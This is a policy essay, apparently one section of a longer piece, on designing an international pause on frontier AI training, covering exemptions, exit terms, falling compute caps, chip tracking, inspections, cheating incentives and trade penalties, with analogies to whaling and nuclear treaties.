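This could change in 2027. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but a law slowing AI development would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

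## Which clauses would keep an AI pause in force?

A pause on frontier AI would need stricter clauses than the whaling ban has, because weak demand helped keep that ban in force and would not help an AI pause. Someone other than the developer would have to approve exemptions, a country that wanted to leave would have to give up its chips first, and the cap on training would have to fall every year without a new vote. Inspectors could probably keep track of the largest data centers, but not of small ones or of research. The best penalty would be to cut off a country's supply of chips, but that will work less well as more countries learn to make their own.

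Roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and armed forces want the technology too. An AI pause would therefore face strong pressure from the first day.

It helps that few companies work at the frontier, but a pause that bound only OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta would probably leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

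### Who should approve exemptions?

An AI pause should not let developers grant their own exemptions. Japan's government could approve its own research whaling, but when American virus research was paused, the agency that funded it decided which projects could continue.

Outside approval matters even more in AI, because safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. For example, training models on human ratings began partly as safety work and then helped turn chatbots into popular products. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

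Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a technical body could let safety tests, medical projects and self-driving cars exceed the cap, but the United States or China could veto any such decision. Before any sizable training run, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and it could use only methods on an approved list.

A clause that lets governments veto each other's safety projects takes the decision away from the developer but gives a rival government a say. American officials might block a Chinese safety project because it could also help Chinese companies, and Chinese officials might block American projects for the same reason. A better clause would set a deadline for decisions and require a written reason for each veto.

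The developer should also have to justify the amount of compute, much as the World Court expected Japan to justify the number of whales. A developer that asks for 10^24 FLOP should have to show why 10^23 is not enough. It should not be allowed to sell the resulting model, just as the rules on ocean fertilization say nobody should profit directly from an experiment.

Most proposals leave existing models in use, because a pause that switched off every chatbot would have little chance of adoption. Scher and colleagues point out that training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow cables at sites without permission to train.

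But slow cables would not stop a finished model from doing AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests monitoring what people ask models to do, or restricting chips so that they run only approved models. The exemption should therefore depend on the use as well as the model. A company could use a model to answer customers' questions but not to design the next model. Customers do AI research too, so the company would have to screen their requests.

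Military sites are the most likely loophole. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive data centers, because governments might not sign otherwise. But a government that controls what inspectors see at its own site has much the same freedom as Japan had when it issued its own permits for scientific whaling.

### How quickly could a country that left start again?

Japan was free to hunt whales commercially about six months after giving notice of withdrawal, whereas no country can leave the Antarctic mining ban before 2053. For an AI pause, the length of the notice period matters less than what a country could do after leaving.

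A country that resumes whaling kills some whales each year, which gives others time to respond. AI training could break a pause much faster. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips would reach their draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. The same chips would need about two months to match the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Large clusters lose time to faults and coordination, so real runs would take somewhat longer.

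Requiring a year's notice before a country withdraws would warn the other members but would not slow that country down after it left. Taking away its chips would slow it down, because it would then need new chips and a data center to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

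The exit clause should therefore require a country to hand over or disable its large clusters before its membership ends, as Scher and colleagues propose. A country determined to leave might refuse, so they also suggest technical safeguards. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license.

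Governments may not want to give a rival an off switch for their data centers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure ways to control chips remotely could take two to five years to develop. A country that gave up all its chips would still have its researchers and copies of its models, which fit on ordinary storage drives.

### Would strict terms keep the most important countries out?

Terms this strict could drive away the governments a pause needs most. The right to object kept Norway in the whaling convention, and the walk-out clause brought the United States into the Antarctic ban. But an exception for one country would do more harm to an AI pause. The whaling ban still protected whales from other fleets after Norway opted out, whereas a single exempt country at the frontier of AI could build the kind of system the pause is supposed to prevent.

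It would be safer to offer reluctant governments a higher cap on training compute than an easier exit from the agreement. The 1963 test ban made a similar compromise by leaving underground nuclear tests legal. AI proposals leave plenty of room to bargain over the cap. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory compare four draft agreements that set a firm limit. One bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another bans those above 10^25, and the other two ban only those above 10^27.

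A cap of 10^27 FLOP is twice the size of the largest known training run, so it would barely constrain anyone at first. It would still establish the inspections and chip registers that a lower cap needs, and governments could lower the cap later. But companies could keep building stronger models in the meantime, which is unacceptable to people who think today's models are already close to dangerous.

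A pause would not need every country at the start. In the conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues estimate that a pact between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. They want nearly all countries to join eventually, in return for access to chips and AI services, but only a few to have the power to change the terms. That would make the treaty quicker to amend than the whaling Schedule, but smaller countries would have to accept rules they could not change, and some would surely resent it.

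### Should a pause have an end date?

The whaling ban has lasted partly because it never needed renewal. The halts to nuclear testing and bird flu research outlasted their end dates, but people hesitated to be the first to resume. AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to resume, and a lead of a few months is valuable to them, so putting an end date on an AI pause would be risky.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a fixed time limit, followed by a vote on extending it, as a simple stopgap while governments work out better conditions. But if developers were confident the vote would fail, they could spend the pause preparing to speed up. If the treaty gave the United States and China each a veto, either could also end the pause by refusing to renew it.

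A rule that continues until governments replace it avoids both problems, but members who like the rule have no reason to finish reviewing it. The whaling commission's review, for example, remains unfinished. A government that joined expecting a short pause could then reasonably say that the others had misled it.

Governments could instead agree to lift the pause once developers meet stated safety conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest progress in alignment and strong controls on misuse. This sounds like the fairest option, but someone has to decide whether developers have met the conditions. The 2010 geoengineering decision has no clear way to end because it does not say who judges whether its conditions have been met.

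Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Such tests can clear weak models, but are less useful for deciding whether to trust a very capable model that passes most of them.

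The best choice is probably a pause with no end date, conditions for lifting it, and a named panel to judge whether they have been met. The panel should publish its findings on set dates, and governments should have to vote on them within a few months. Deadlock would still leave the pause in place, which is the safer mistake if the dangers are as great as supporters believe, but a serious one if they are not.

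### What would a fixed cap allow after three years?

A zero catch limit means the same thing every year, but a fixed compute cap allows stronger models as training becomes more efficient.

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a threefold gain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team expects about twentyfold, with an even wider range.

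If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it improves a thousandfold in three years. A run at the 10^24 FLOP cap could then achieve what takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. To keep the allowed capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by a thousand.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run could match after three years | Cap needed to hold capability constant | Time to reach that lower cap on 16 H100s |
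|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 months |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 days |
| 10 times | 10^27 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 18 hours |
| 20 times | 8 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 hours |

If Ho's best guess is right, a legal training run in the third year could match one twice the size of Grok 4's. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the legal run would still fall far short of that.

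The change can also be measured by what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scores 1.77 and GPT-5 at its high setting (2025) scores 2.65. The paper estimates that better software alone adds about 0.3 points a year to models trained with the same compute. At that rate, three years of better software would add about 0.9 points, roughly the difference between those two models.

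The formula also links the scale to the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A gain of 0.9 points corresponds to tasks about 28 times as long. Without a cap, the best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year. By these figures, a fixed cap would cut the yearly gain by a little less than half, although models trained under it would also start from a lower level.

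These rates come from years when research and computing power were both growing quickly, and a cap might slow the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured improvement came from a few changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefits of that switch grow with the size of the training run, so developers under a cap would miss some of them. Developers also make gains by training small models on the output of larger ones. Ho notes that this makes existing abilities cheaper to reproduce but does not by itself create greater ones.

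*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow improvements in algorithms dramatically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI systems that do research could also make progress faster than in the past. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable figure for planning, but not a forecast of what would happen during a pause.

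### How should governments vote on the cap?

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a cap that governments revise once a year will be ten times too loose just before each revision. It will be about 1.5 times too loose if they revise it every two months, and a thousand times too loose if they wait for a review conference every three years.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower cap by withholding approval, leaving in place the old cap, which would allow stronger models every month. A rule that makes limits hard to change, like the three-quarters rule in whaling, would thus preserve an AI cap that weakens over time, which the whaling limit does not.

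The cap should therefore fall automatically. The technical body could test models trained under the cap, estimate how much efficiency had improved and publish a lower cap every two months. Stopping a reduction or raising the cap would require every country on the governing council to agree. Members should have no right to exempt themselves by objecting, because a country that kept the old cap would gain an advantage with each reduction.

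Governments would give up a lot of control, and estimates of efficiency gains are poor. If the cap fell tenfold each year but efficiency only doubled, the cap would be 125 times too strict after three years and would forbid harmless work. The treaty could limit how much the cap falls each year and require a unanimous vote to exceed that limit.

An automatic cap can also become too low to enforce. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and if the cap fell tenfold a year, such a cluster could exceed it within a day by the third year. Lowering the cap can therefore sustain a pause for two or three years, but a longer pause would also have to slow the research that makes training more efficient.

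### Would a pause end in a surge?

Critics worry that chips would pile up during a pause, letting developers race ahead once it ended. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's total stock grew that fast during a three-year pause, it would be about 16 times as large at the end. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, but they would still need chips to run existing ones.

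A pause's effect on risk depends partly on when it happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a world that faces some risk for as long as a dangerous AI system exists, and some each time developers build a stronger one. In this model, an early pause can lower the total risk even if researchers learn nothing from it, because developers later pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that begins after about month 13 in the model raises the total risk.

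That result depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly risk from new advances. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, because people have no time to notice and fix problems, even an early pause could backfire. This seems quite possible, so a treaty should try to prevent a surge.

A pause agreement could limit chip production and, once the pause ended, raise the cap on training compute gradually. Scher and colleagues would let the governing council limit yearly chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. After the pause, governments could triple the compute cap every six months. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the cap would reach the size of Grok 4's training run in about three years. Chip makers would oppose production limits, and anyone who had bought chips hoping for a quick restart would lose money.

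### What can inspectors check?

Antarctic inspectors could easily find a mine, but they cannot tell from a seabed survey how a government intends to use the results. Inspectors enforcing an AI pause could find a large data center but would struggle to find a small one or to know what researchers are working on.

New chips are the easiest to control. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. Three companies make the specialized memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could register every chip at the factory, track it to an approved data center and halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

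Inspectors could also check what declared chips are doing by installing cameras, measuring power use and repeating parts of a training run to see whether the results match the developer's account. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a whole cluster's data traffic in a way both sides could trust. Some of these methods are not ready, so the treaty should require chips to stay off whenever inspectors cannot confirm how the chips are being used, since cutting the power is simple and easy to check.

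Hidden chips are much harder to find. In one test, software that looked for data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment. The table compares how easy clusters are to spot with how long they would take to perform large training runs. The first is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions, and the second on the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

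| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 160 years | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 16 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 19 months | Large cooling plant that satellites can usually detect |
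| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 2 months | Difficult to conceal |

A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore break a 10^24 cap in less than two weeks, but would need many years to match the largest known run. This is a strong practical argument for a higher cap. Governments that want a cap as low as 10^24 would have to rely on sales records, intelligence services and informants to find small clusters.

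They also have to account for the chips that already exist. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might stay hidden if its owner made enough effort to hide it. Because the stock grows every year, governments should start registering chips before they agree on a pause.

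Research is even harder to verify. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models required fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one.

Scher lists 28 ways to check research, many of them aimed at people instead of machines. Governments could place full-time auditors in AI companies, as the United States has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. They could also reward informants, as an American financial regulator does by paying them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, a total of more than $2 billion since 2010. Monitoring people could work while only thousands or tens of thousands have the right skills. If AI systems take over the research, a cheater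 will need fewer people who might talk, and can copy the systems onto any suitable computer.

### Would a pause reward cheating?

An honest country could lose its lead if a rival trained in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this with two countries, a leader and a follower. If the follower starts cheating as soon as the pause begins, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The time shrinks because the follower has more computing power by then to close the same capability gap.

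In a two-year pause, a country that started cheating after 12 months would therefore catch up before the 21st month. A rule that gave the leader a year to detect the violation and restart its program might be fast enough at the start of the pause, but would be too slow by then. The treaty should shorten the time allowed for detection and response each year, or limit the growth in chips so that cheating does not become faster.

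The draft by Scher and colleagues would give an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. These deadlines start only when someone complains, so most of the danger lies in the time before anyone notices a violation. The draft also lets members demand inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, but no member has ever used it. A fixed number of random inspections each year would be more reliable than a right that governments hesitate to use.

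### Which penalties would work?

The Montreal Protocol required its members to restrict trade with nonmembers, whereas American presidents could choose whether to punish whaling countries and rarely did. An AI treaty should also make its trade measures automatic. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to nonmembers, which would give a country that wanted chips a good reason to join.

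The ozone treaty's restrictions protected manufacturers at home, but a chip maker loses sales when its government closes a market. That government would face constant pressure to make exceptions, so no single government should have the power to grant them.

Taiwan complicates any such arrangement, because most advanced AI chips come from there and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could cover its chip factories if China tolerated it.

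Control over chips will probably weaken with time. China already has a growing chip industry, and a cutoff would give it and others more reason to invest. Koopmanschap and Barten think that the supply chain is unlikely to spread out much in the coming years and that nobody could now build an advanced chip factory in secret. But a country outside the treaty could build one openly. It might not need the best chips either. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, a country with a tenth of the computing power is only about a year behind.

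Governments should therefore use the threat of a cutoff early, to persuade countries to join. They should also control factory equipment more tightly than chips, because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues would require the council's unanimous approval for every sale of such equipment, even between members.

None of this would do much to restrain the United States or China. In the draft, either country could veto a finding that it had broken the rules. The treaty should at least deny the accused country a vote. Even then, the main penalty would be that the other country resumed training, which is how the nuclear test moratorium ended in 1961.

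A treaty could make that threat less destructive by allowing a limited response. If inspectors found that one country had trained a model with ten times the permitted compute, the other could train one such model under supervision, while the cap still applied to all other training. This would remove much of the gain from cheating without ending the pause. It would also put two stronger models into the world instead of one, so it makes sense only as long as a single violation would not be catastrophic.
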